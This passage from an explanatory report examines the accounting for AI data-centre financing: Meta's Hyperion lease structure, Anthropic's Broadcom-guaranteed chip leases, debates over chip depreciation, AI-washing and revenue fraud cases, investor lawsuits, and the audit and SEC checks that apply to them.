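3. Laidley, a company that Beignet owns, will own the finished campus and rent all of it to Meta. The investment newsletter findvalue23, in *Study*, says that the first lease starts in June 2029 and that there are five terms of four years each.
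4. Meta guaranteed part of the campus's residual value, meaning what it is worth if Meta leaves. Meta says the guarantee lasts for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions apply, it will make a capped payment based on the campus's value at the time.

Bonds sold in late 2025 for 24 years mature in 2049, when the fifth lease would also end. Meta has to decide whether to renew after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, so the guarantee seems to cover all four decisions. Suppose Meta left after eight years, when the bondholders were still owed $20 billion and the campus would sell for $12 billion. A guarantee of the full $20 billion would cost Meta $8 billion, and the bondholders would lose nothing. The cap and conditions could reduce the actual payment.

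Meta also carries much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23, Meta covers costs beyond 105 percent of the budget and must pay full rent even if the buildings are late, though it gets the money back gradually as credits.

findvalue23 thinks the purpose of the four-year terms was to stop rating agencies from counting 20 years of rent as debt. The terms also matter under GAAP. A tenant records a liability for the period it has committed to, plus any extension it is "reasonably certain" to take. If the rent were $2.5 billion a year and the interest rate 6 percent, Meta would record about $8.7 billion for one term and $28.7 billion for all five. Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books* described debt of this kind as never officially appearing on technology companies' balance sheets. That is right about the bonds, but some of the rent will appear there when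 the leases begin.

Meta says the short lease terms give it flexibility. But a tenant that has filled a campus with its own chips, and might owe billions if it left, has strong reasons to stay. Meta and its auditor will have to judge whether those reasons make renewal reasonably certain.

### Whether Meta controls the venture

Under the test in force since 2010, Meta has to consolidate Beignet if it has both power over the venture's main activities and significant exposure to its results. Meta's 20 percent stake, residual value guarantee and promise to cover overruns clearly give it enough exposure. Consolidation therefore depends on whether Meta has that power, and Meta states in its 2025 annual report, as IFR quotes it, that it does not.

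The best argument for Meta not consolidating the venture is that a landlord's results depend mostly on borrowing, selling the property and finding the next tenant. If Blue Owl's funds control those decisions, Meta is a customer with a minority stake. The argument for consolidating is that Blue Owl is an investment firm, while Meta knows how to build and run data centres and will operate this one. Meta's decisions on construction, maintenance and renewal could affect the venture more than anything Blue Owl decides. The 2003 version of the rule, which focused on expected losses, might have required Meta to consolidate.

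Meta's auditor, EY, listed the arrangement as a critical audit matter, the PCAOB's term for an issue that required especially difficult judgment. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) imprecisely reported this as a warning. IFR explains that such a listing does not qualify the auditor's opinion. An auditor can find a question complex and still be confident of the answer, so IFR goes a little too far when it also tells investors to read the listing as a sign of a borderline call.

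Meta disclosed a maximum possible loss of $45.95 billion as of the end of 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*. Its equity stake accounted for only $1.83 billion of that. The total can exceed the project's $27 billion cost because it also includes lease commitments and future funding. The exposure may have grown since, because Meta raised its planned investment in the campus to more than $50 billion in July 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

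Critics have compared such deals with earlier scandals. The Straits Times says they show that a lesson of the 2008 financial crisis has been forgotten. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, reports a study of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The article likens the companies' methods to Enron's but notes that all of the methods are legal. The deals resemble Enron's in their use of separate entities, but Enron's finance chief made secret oral promises to repay a bank's equity, whereas Meta announced its guarantee in a press release.

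In *A Look At Litigation Risks From Financing The AI Buildout*, Johannesson makes the narrower criticism that this kind of financing can open a gap between how a company's accounts present a project and how much the company could lose on it. Meta's note on its maximum loss partly closes that gap for investors who read it.

### The chips that Anthropic rents

Anthropic rents Google's AI chips from AI XPV Platform, a new company whose debt Broadcom partly guarantees. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1, Reconstructed From the Public Record* noted reports that the parties intended to keep the debt off the balance sheet. Investors were still arranging the debt at that point and expected it to be about $36 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the final amount at $34.5 billion. AI XPV Platform draws the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and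 Anthropic's rent over five years repays the lenders.

| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold. Broadcom then covers what the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B lenders, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI notes that this difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 lenders also have a claim on the money ahead of the B lenders.

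The control test is harder to apply here than at Hyperion because Anthropic uses the equipment, Broadcom would bear most of a large loss and could take over after a default, and outside lenders supply the cash. In *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, Cape Fear Advisors treat the new company as a variable interest entity and quote Broadcom's statement that use of the capacity is "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success".

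Anthropic still has to record the rent, even if only the new company records the debt. Its S-1 describes its equipment contracts with Broadcom as five-year leases. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases of all kinds that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases appear only in the notes until they begin, and the total does not show how much relates to AI XPV Platform. An investor who looked only at capital spending would have seen $482 million for the half-year.

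The S-1's exhibits also contain a contract that lets Anthropic pay rent with debt. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it under an equipment lease. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of notes would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Anthropic still records the rent as a cost but pays no cash until the notes fall due, so its cash flow looks better in the meantime.

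Lenders seem willing to repeat the structure. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged another $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Epoch AI also counts about $15.2 billion of debt for five data centres, where Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if the operator, Fluidstack, stops paying rent.

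Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its Broadcom leases. Anthropic will therefore need several generations of chips to fill the same buildings, and the yearly cost of each generation depends on how long the chips remain useful.

### Three years or six

Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips that earn $18 billion a year before depreciation. It can spread the cost over three years, at $20 billion a year, or over six, at $10 billion. The table leaves out tax and interest.

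| Profit, $ billion | Years 1 and 2, each | Year 3 | Years 4 to 6, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year estimate, chips earn for six years | −2 | −2 | 18 | 48 |
| Six-year estimate, chips earn for six years | 8 | 8 | 8 | 48 |
| Three-year estimate, chips earn for three years | −2 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Six-year estimate, chips earn for three years | 8 | −22 | 0 | −6 |

In the last row, the company reports $16 billion of profit over two years and then writes off the remaining $30 billion at the end of the third. The total is the same as with a cautious estimate, but shareholders learn about the loss two years later.

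The effect is larger for a company that keeps buying. If it spends $60 billion at the start of every year, depreciation in the third year is $60 billion under the three-year estimate and $30 billion under the six-year estimate. By the sixth year, it is $60 billion under both. A long estimate therefore raises reported profit most while spending is growing, as it is at the large AI companies now.

These are the estimates the companies used for most of their servers in 2025, which cover AI chips as well as ordinary machines:

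| Company | Expected life | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Raised from five to six in 2024; cut to five for some servers and network equipment in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Six years | Raised from four in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to six years | Raised from four in July 2022 |
| Meta | Five and a half years | Raised from five in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | In use since 2023 |

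Alphabet's change reduced its depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023. In January 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its equipment would last, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon said that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, and expected the change to lower that year's operating profit by about $700 million. Meta expected its change to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both estimates could be right, because the two companies own different equipment and use it differently, but the contrast shows how much discretion managers have in making these estimates.

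### Burry's criticism and the replies

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, attacked these estimates on X in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia's chips have a product cycle of two to three years, so companies buying more of them should not have lengthened their estimates of how long their equipment would last. He estimated that the large cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profit by about 27 percent and Meta's by about 21 percent. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if investors agreed.

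Nvidia replied in its November 2025 memo to analysts that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips last in practice. It said A100 chips, launched in 2020, were still heavily used and profitable for their owners. Releasing a new model every two years does not by itself make the old one worthless. But Jensen Huang had joked in March 2025 that once the next generation was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to chips launched in 2022. Nvidia benefits when buyers expect its chips to keep their value, but also when owners think their old chips have lost value and buy the new model.

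Burry answered that a chip can be busy without creating much value. This is his strongest point, because it applies even if chips do last six years. Suppose a $30,000 chip earns $12,000 above its running costs in the first year and a quarter less each year after that. It is worth running for all six years, since it still earns about $2,800 in the last. But with depreciation of $5,000 a year, its owner reports a $7,000 profit in the first year and losses in the last two. By charging the same amount each year, the owner assumes that the chip is about as useful in its sixth year as in its first. A company with many new chips therefore looks more profitable than it will when they age.

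The public evidence doesn't establish that this is fraud. The companies publish their useful-life estimates and the effect of major changes, so an analyst can recalculate profit using a shorter life, as Burry did. An estimate is fraudulent only if managers don't believe it or are reckless about whether it is true. Most of the increases in estimated life came before AI chips dominated spending and were based on experience with ordinary servers, so the companies may have made an honest mistake.

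### What older chips still earn

Rental prices are better evidence than either side's arguments, but they have moved in both directions. Renting one of Nvidia's H100 chips, the main Hopper model, cost up to about $8 an hour in 2023 and often $2 to $3 in 2025. Amazon cut its price for H100 machines by about 44 percent in June 2025, then raised its price for some reserved machines with the slightly newer H200 by about 15 percent in January 2026. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company's A100s were fully booked and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95 percent of the original price when their contract ended.

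Anthropic's contract with SpaceX also shows that a developer short of capacity will pay heavily for chips that are not the latest model. Augment reports that the original price of $1.25 billion a month bought the use of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a site that opened in 2024. If the price covered only those chips, the rate was up to $7.80 per chip per hour. That is unusually high, and Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic told investors its short-term computing costs much more than comparable capacity under long contracts.

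On this evidence a three-year life looks too short, at least while computing is scarce. The evidence that chips will last six years is weaker. Customers began receiving H100s in late 2022, so the oldest will not reach six years until late 2028, and most are newer. The A100s are older, but companies bought many fewer AI chips then. Old equipment also keeps its value in a shortage because customers cannot get anything better, so its price now may be a poor guide to its price later, as the price of fibre capacity in 1999 was to its price in 2001.

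AI XPV Platform's lenders have taken a middle position. They expect five years of rent to repay them, so they don't need the chips to be worth much in the sixth year unless Anthropic defaults. The five-year term can also affect Anthropic's accounts. Under GAAP, companies commonly treat a lease much like a purchase with borrowed money if it covers at least 75 percent of the equipment's remaining life. A five-year lease meets that threshold if the chips have a six-year life (83 percent) but not if they have a seven-year life (71 percent).

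### Contracted, built, powered and used

AI companies often describe their data centres in megawatts but do not always say how much of that capacity exists. SiliconANGLE's *The AI boom's missing balance-sheet question* (2026), a guest column by Neil Osnato, separates several stages between a request for power and lasting demand, and argues that each needs its own evidence. For instance, a contract for electricity does not prove that the power will arrive by the time the building opens. Four of these stages matter most for reading accounts, and the table's last column applies them to an imaginary campus.

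| Capacity | What it means | Evidence | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | A customer has agreed to pay for it | Signed contract | 1,000 |
| Built | The building and equipment are in place | Inspection, delivery records | 600 |
| Powered | Electricity is connected and the equipment can run | Utility and test records | 400 |
| Used | Chips are doing work | Usage logs | 300 |

The owner could truthfully call this campus fully contracted or 75 percent used, because the 300 megawatts in use are 75 percent of the powered capacity. They are only 30 percent of the capacity customers have signed for. CoreWeave publishes two of these measures, and at the end of September 2025 it had about 590 megawatts of active power and 2,900 under contract.

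Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *CoreWeave* that, under CoreWeave's published contracts, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. Lenders still lend against those contracts, and CoreWeave expected its next such loan to cover more than 90 percent of the related capital spending.

"Used" can also mean different things. A cloud company can count a chip as used because a customer has rented it, even if the customer leaves it idle. Analysts of the fibre boom had the same problem, because a lit strand could carry little traffic. GAAP does not require a company to report what share of its chips is rented or what share is running. Oracle chose to announce its high figure, but a company with a low one could stay silent unless idle capacity had become a trend material to investors.

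### When idle chips reduce profit

As with fibre, depreciation starts once a chip is ready for use, so an installed chip with no customer reduces profit every month. A chip waiting for a building or a power connection is usually recorded as construction in progress and is not yet depreciated. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could have chips it could not plug in for lack of powered space. If $60 billion of chips with a six-year life waited six months, their owner would postpone $5 billion of depreciation while newer models made the chips less valuable.

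The rule for rented space is stricter. A company that leases a data hall normally starts recording the rent as an expense once it controls the hall, even if its chips have not arrived.

A company must test equipment for impairment when there are signs that it may not recover the recorded value, such as a sharp fall in market prices or a plan to retire the equipment early. The company first adds up the cash it expects from the equipment, without discounting later years. It writes the equipment down only if that total is below the recorded value, and the new value is what a buyer would pay.

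| $ billion | Mild fall in demand | Severe fall in demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded value of the chips | 30 | 30 |
| Cash the company expects from them | 33 | 28 |
| What a buyer would pay | 24 | 20 |
| Write-down | 0 | 10 |

In the first case, the company records no loss even though the chips would sell for $6 billion less than their recorded value. A slightly worse forecast leads to a $10 billion write-down all at once. The company also tests equipment as a group when it cannot separate the cash flows, so income from busy chips can hide the weakness of idle ones. Investors therefore cannot assume that the chips are worth their recorded value just because the company has not written them down.

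WorldCom's false entries were different in kind because they recorded payments for expired line use as assets. A chip that is idle this month can still earn money for years, so its owner is right to record it as an asset, and the dispute is over how quickly to reduce its value. WorldCom also broke its own written policy and hid the entries from its auditor, while the cloud companies publish the useful lives they assign to their equipment.

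An AI company would repeat WorldCom's entries if it recorded last quarter's bill for unused cloud capacity as an asset. Leaving working chips in construction in progress to avoid depreciation would resemble what WorldCom did with its false assets in 2001. Choosing a six-year life for chips to meet a profit target, while engineers planned to scrap them after three, could also be fraud, but the evidence would be in internal documents rather than the published accounts. Outsiders can more easily check for chips left in construction in progress. If the construction-in-progress balance keeps growing faster than capital spending while the company says its new data centres are opening on time, investors should ask what the balance includes.

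## Fraud charges and investor lawsuits against AI companies

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator has found that a leading AI developer or a large cloud company misstated its accounts during the AI build-out. The companies that authorities have accused of fraud are much smaller, and some of them barely used AI. Investors have sued larger companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but mainly over statements about growth, costs and capacity rather than accounting entries.

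### False claims about technology

The SEC's first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI, were against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". SEC (2024) found that Delphia did not have the technology it described, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In March 2024, Delphia settled for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

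In April 2025, prosecutors and the SEC brought a more serious case against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. The app was supposed to let users buy from any retail website with a single tap. The Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that he told investors AI did this without human help, except in "edge cases". According to the indictment, the true automation rate was "effectively zero" because hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger raised more than $40 million.

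Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), a law firm's review of such cases, adds that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93 to 97 percent and allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly. The Information reported on the human workers in 2022, as Fortune (2025) noted, and Nate collapsed in 2023.

Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, with a hearing in the criminal case set for 5 November. He had told investors that people handled some orders, so much will depend on whether he knew how many. Prosecutors say he restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate and told staff the rate was a trade secret. If true, this would be strong evidence that he knew.

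Prosecutors have won a conviction at Kubient, an advertising technology company. Before it sold shares to the public in 2020, Kubient said its AI tool had prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. According to the SEC, the company had no data to support this claim. It had also recorded about $1.3 million of revenue for tests of customers' data that it never ran. Paul Roberts, its former chief executive, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

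### False revenue

Builder.ai, a London app-building start-up backed by Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, sought an emergency loan in 2024 and told lenders to expect $220 million of revenue that year. The actual figure was about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025). TechInformed puts it at $55 million and reports that the company also cut its 2023 revenue figure from $180 million to $45 million. The 2023 revision is more serious because a company should know its past sales, whereas it can honestly miss a forecast by a wide margin.

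Builder.ai began lowering its sales figures in the summer of 2024 but confirmed this publicly only when reporters asked in March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025). It then admitted that it had cut six months of sales figures by about 25 percent, and it hired auditors to examine two years of accounts. By late May it had announced insolvency proceedings.

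Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) then reported that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company, had billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. Unnamed sources said that in many cases neither company had provided anything. VerSe's chief executive, Umang Bedi, denied this and showed the news site Entrackr invoices, cloud usage records, software releases and data from advertising campaigns, according to Entrackr's *VerSe denies revenue manipulation charges, calls claims baseless and defamatory*.

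If those records are genuine, they contradict the claim that the companies exchanged only invoices. But whether Builder.ai should have recorded the revenue also depends, as in AOL's deals, on whether each side needed the services and paid a fair price.

In May 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked Builder.ai for its accounting policies and a customer list, which is not the same as filing charges. In April 2026, an Indian agency filed a criminal complaint against the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal. The complaint concerns money from Videocon, a failed electronics maker, not Builder.ai's sales. Haseeb reports in *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* that Duggal's representative called the charges baseless. The evidence about Builder.ai's revenue therefore still comes from its own restatement and press reports.

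The allegations against iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software to businesses, are more detailed. Shortly after listing on Nasdaq in April 2024, it reported 2023 revenue of about $421 million, more than 1,000 business customers and 4.4 million users. An indictment unsealed in April 2026 alleges that at least 90 percent of the revenue was fabricated, which would leave at most about $42 million. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged method. Unlike AOL, whose partners were real businesses, the company allegedly signed contracts with entities that employees, friends and relatives controlled, sent them money from investors and lenders, and took it back as payment from customers.

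In August 2024, the short seller Hindenburg Research accused iLearningEngines of faking revenue. Shares of iLearningEngines fell by more than half, and the company filed for bankruptcy that December. Prosecutors have charged its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi, with securities fraud, wire fraud and running a continuing financial crimes enterprise. The charges have not been proven.

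The Department of Justice charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere, which made a chatbot for schools, with fraud (*CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors allege that she told investors AllHere had revenue of $3.7 million in 2020, when it had about $11,000.

### What investors have to prove

Investors in iLearningEngines sued before prosecutors acted, but Deborah Chasanow, a federal judge in Maryland, permanently dismissed their suit on 20 March 2026, four weeks before the indictment became public.

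Most investor suits for fraud rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Investors must prove that the defendant knowingly or recklessly made a material false or misleading statement, that they relied on the statement when they traded, and that the falsehood caused their loss. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume reliance because the market price reflects public statements.

Buyers in a public offering can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in a registration document such as an S-1.

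| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone who traded while the falsehood affected the price | Buyers who can trace their securities to the offering |
| Intent | Investors must prove knowledge or recklessness | Not required |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove that the falsehood caused it | The defendant must prove that something else did |
| Missing information | Counts only if it makes something the company did say misleading | Also counts if the rules required the company to include it |

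In 2024, the Supreme Court confirmed that investors suing for fraud under Rule 10b-5 must identify a statement that an omission made misleading, which is the limit in the table's bottom row. The SEC, however, can act on the omission alone if an annual report leaves out a known trend, such as a growing number of idle chips.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes fraud suits even harder to bring. The complaint must set out facts that make deliberate or reckless deception at least as likely as any innocent explanation. Investors usually cannot demand internal documents until a judge finds the complaint strong enough, so they have to rely on public records and what former employees tell them.

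According to Cole Schotz's *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake 'Fake Revenue' Suit*, the iLearningEngines investors showed that the company shared many staff with Experion, its "technology partner", but not that the revenue was false or that the executives knew it was. Judge Chasanow also held that Hindenburg's report did not legally count as revealing the truth to the market, partly because Hindenburg had disclaimed any promise of accuracy. The Section 11 claims failed because the plaintiffs could not trace their shares to the offerings. The judge also refused to give the plaintiffs early access to documents, according to Paul Hastings (2026), which represented former directors.

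The dismissal meant that the complaint was inadequate but did not establish that the revenue was real. Prosecutors can subpoena bank records, which are the obvious place to look for circular payments. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Company Investor Drops Revenue Accounting Suit* (2026) reported that another investor dropped a similar suit on 2 April, two weeks before the indictment became public, but kept the right to refile it.

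### Suits over data centres and AI spending

Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026). These made up 13 percent of the main filings but $385 billion of the $529 billion in alleged losses. The loss figures add up the falls in companies' market value when the supposed truth came out, so they depend heavily on company size. A 5 percent fall at a company worth $3 trillion adds $150 billion to the total, whether or not the company misled investors.

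*Inflated AI claims are under fire* (Weiner, 2026) reports that most AI-related suits of the past five years have alleged that companies exaggerated what their AI could do. Suits about building and paying for AI infrastructure are newer.

CoreWeave shareholders sued the company in a New Jersey federal court in January 2026, alleging that it overstated its ability to meet customer demand and understated the risk of relying on one outside data centre developer. In November 2025, CoreWeave had cut its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion because a developer was late. Its shares fell 16 percent the next day. CoreWeave said the affected customer had agreed to a new schedule that preserved the contract's full value. That suggests the revenue was only delayed, but the fraud claim depends on what CoreWeave knew about the developer's delays when it issued its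 earlier forecasts.

Oracle's bondholders sued in a New York state court the same month, over $18 billion of bonds it had sold in September 2025. The offering documents said that Oracle "may" need to borrow more. The bondholders allege that Oracle already knew it would, because about seven weeks later it was seeking another $38 billion for data centres to serve OpenAI. The bonds lost value, and the bondholders sued under the 1933 Act, so they do not need to prove intent. Oracle can answer that its huge contract with OpenAI was in the news before the bond sale, so any buyer could have expected more borrowing. Shareholders also sued Oracle for fraud in Delaware in early 2026, alleging that it hid how far its spending would run ahead of its revenue.

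A public pension fund sued Microsoft in June 2026. According to *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit* (Levine, 2026), the fund alleges that Microsoft described its AI business as thriving while knowing that its Copilot assistants were struggling and that demand for AI was straining Azure, its cloud business. Microsoft had repeatedly told investors that it was short of computing capacity. Those warnings should help it defend against the Azure claim, but not the Copilot claim.

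The suits against CoreWeave, Oracle and Microsoft concern disclosure, not false revenue. A suit against SES AI, a battery company that also sells AI software, is closer to the AOL case. According to Levi & Korsinsky's *Securities Lawsuit Alert* (2026), the suit alleges that SES AI bought services from other companies that bought its software in return. The alert is an advertisement by a plaintiffs' law firm seeking clients, so it is weak evidence that the deals were improper.

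An older case against Nvidia may be more relevant to the large AI companies. In 2022 the SEC found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much cryptocurrency miners had contributed to growth in its sales of gaming chips in fiscal 2018. The SEC objected that investors could not judge whether the growth would last without knowing who was buying, but it did not say that the revenue was false. Nvidia paid $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC could make a similar argument about chip sales to companies that Nvidia funds, if those sales were material and Nvidia's disclosures misled investors.

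### Forecasts and initial public offerings

The 1995 Act also protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong. A forecast is protected if the company labels it as one and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without adequate warnings, it is protected unless investors prove that the speaker knew it was false, and proof of recklessness is not enough.

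Suppose a cloud company says, "We expect to have 500 megawatts running by June, and construction is on schedule." The first half is a forecast, but the second is a statement about the present. If the builder has already reported a three-month delay, that statement is false and the Act does not protect it. Warning that delays "could" happen gives the company little protection if they have already happened. The bondholders make essentially this complaint about Oracle's use of "may".

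The legal protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Investors can compare an established public company's earlier forecasts with its results over years of audited reports. A company selling shares to the public for the first time usually has no such record, and its owners have a strong motive to be optimistic. Congress therefore left these forecasts under the ordinary rules, including Section 11, which does not require proof of intent, so companies commonly leave detailed profit forecasts out of the prospectus.

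A wrong forecast in a prospectus is not automatically unlawful. Under an older doctrine, courts can find that specific warnings kept a forecast from misleading anyone. The Supreme Court has held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it proves mistaken, though the opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis.

The Act therefore did not protect the predictions in Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus, but it can protect the company's forecasts on later earnings calls. The protection also excludes forecasts within GAAP financial statements, and it does not apply to cases brought by the SEC or to companies that do not yet report to the SEC, such as OpenAI. A run rate would be hard to defend as a forecast in any case, because it is calculated from past revenue and is false if that revenue is false.

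## What regulators and auditors can check

Auditors can demand contracts and ledgers every year, and SEC staff can question a company before it sells any shares to the public, whereas investor lawsuits usually begin after a share price has fallen.

### Five audit checks

PCAOB standards already cover the checks that would help most at AI companies, but they often leave the auditor to decide how extensive those checks should be.

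| Check | PCAOB standard | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the other party to confirm the contract terms and any side promises | AS 2310, confirmations | Lucent's oral promises to Anixter |
| Match sales and purchases between the same companies | AS 2401, fraud; AS 2410, related parties | Global Crossing's swaps, AOL's round trips |
| Trace large manual entries made after a period ends | AS 2401 | WorldCom's "prepaid capacity" |
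| Compare chip lifetimes with resale prices and usage logs | AS 2501, estimates | Telecom networks that owners wrote down years late |
| Find the equipment and check that it has power | AS 1105, audit evidence | WorldCom's false "fiber optic cable" assets |

A confirmation is a question that an auditor sends directly to the other party in a transaction. Auditors have mostly used confirmations to check balances. If Lucent's auditor had asked Anixter whether it had ordered $110 million of equipment, Anixter could truthfully have said yes. A better question would have been whether anyone at Lucent had promised to take the equipment back. An AI supplier's auditor could also ask whether the customer can cancel, and whether the supplier has invested in the customer or agreed to rent its spare capacity. The auditor should send these questions to the customer's lawyers or finance staff, because the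 people who negotiated a secret promise have a reason to hide it.

Under the PCAOB's revised standard, which applies to fiscal years ending from mid-June 2025 onward, auditors should consider confirming the terms of complex or unusual deals but are not required to confirm them. Confirmation also fails when both the company and its counterparty lie, as prosecutors allege happened at iLearningEngines.

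To find reciprocal deals, an auditor can compare the company's customers with its suppliers. That comparison would have identified nine of Global Crossing's 43 capacity sales in the first quarter of 2001. For AI deals, the auditor also needs a list of the companies that the seller has funded or guaranteed. Checking customers against that list would still miss a deal in which a chip maker invests in a developer that rents chips from one of the chip maker's cloud customers, because the developer buys nothing directly from the chip maker. To find such a deal, the auditor would have to find out who uses the chips.

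Under AS 2401, auditors must examine the business purpose of significant unusual transactions. They consider whether the other party could pay without the company's help, and whether the deal is part of a linked series that lacks economic substance. Winstar's software purchase should have failed both tests. But the rule covers only deals outside the normal course of business or that look unusual in their timing, size or nature. A supplier that buys shares in its customers every month could argue that such deals are now normal, but its auditor should reject that argument when the sums are large.

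AS 2401 also requires auditors to test journal entries for signs of fraud, such as round numbers, little explanation, and late entries in rarely used accounts. WorldCom's entries had all these signs. At a company that rents computing, an auditor could search the whole ledger for entries that move a cloud bill from expenses to assets. If managers refuse access, as WorldCom's did, the auditor should tell the audit committee and, if necessary, withhold a clean opinion.

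This test may find a problem late because auditors do it for the annual audit, whereas in a quarterly review they mainly ask questions and make comparisons. WorldCom began capitalizing line costs in April 2001, so the annual test might not have exposed the practice until early 2002.

Auditors should check a company's estimate of how long its chips will last against evidence from outside the accounting department. Suppose a cloud company paid $1 billion for 100,000 chips and depreciates them evenly over six years. After four years the chips are recorded at $333 million, but the auditor finds from usage logs that the company has scrapped 40,000 of them. The company must write off the $133 million still recorded for those chips. The other 60,000 are recorded at $200 million and would sell for $120 million. The lower resale price does not by itself require a write-down, but together with the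 early scrapping it suggests that six years is too long. The auditor should also read the purchasing plan to see when engineers expect to replace the chips.

Auditors normally have to attend a count of material inventory, but no PCAOB standard specifically requires them to inspect equipment in use. An auditor can choose serial numbers from the asset register and look for the chips, then choose chips in the building and look for them in the register. Utility bills and an engineer's test records can show whether the site had enough power to run the chips. Chips are easy to move, so a company with several sites should count the chips at every site on the same day. The auditor also has to check ownership with lenders and lessors, because a count doesn't prove that the company owns the chips.

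### Changes at the PCAOB

These checks protect investors only if auditors do them properly, and the PCAOB's inspections are the main outside test of that. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul both the inspections and a new quality control standard, QC 1000. The standard requires audit firms to identify risks to the quality of their work and respond to them. *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gives its effective date as 15 December 2026.

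In October, Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the PCAOB had revised its agenda after asking for public comments on it for the first time. In November, the PCAOB created five specialist units within its enforcement division, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and moved its work to the SEC, but the plan was dropped after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. For AI companies, the PCAOB's inspections matter more than new standards would, because inspectors can choose the audits of companies with large related deals and ask what the auditors did to test them.

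### What the SEC's staff can ask

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. SEC staff also usually examine a company's first S-1 closely. They send comment letters, and the company answers or amends its filing. Their questions can be specific, as in the letters to SpaceX about its contracts with Anthropic.

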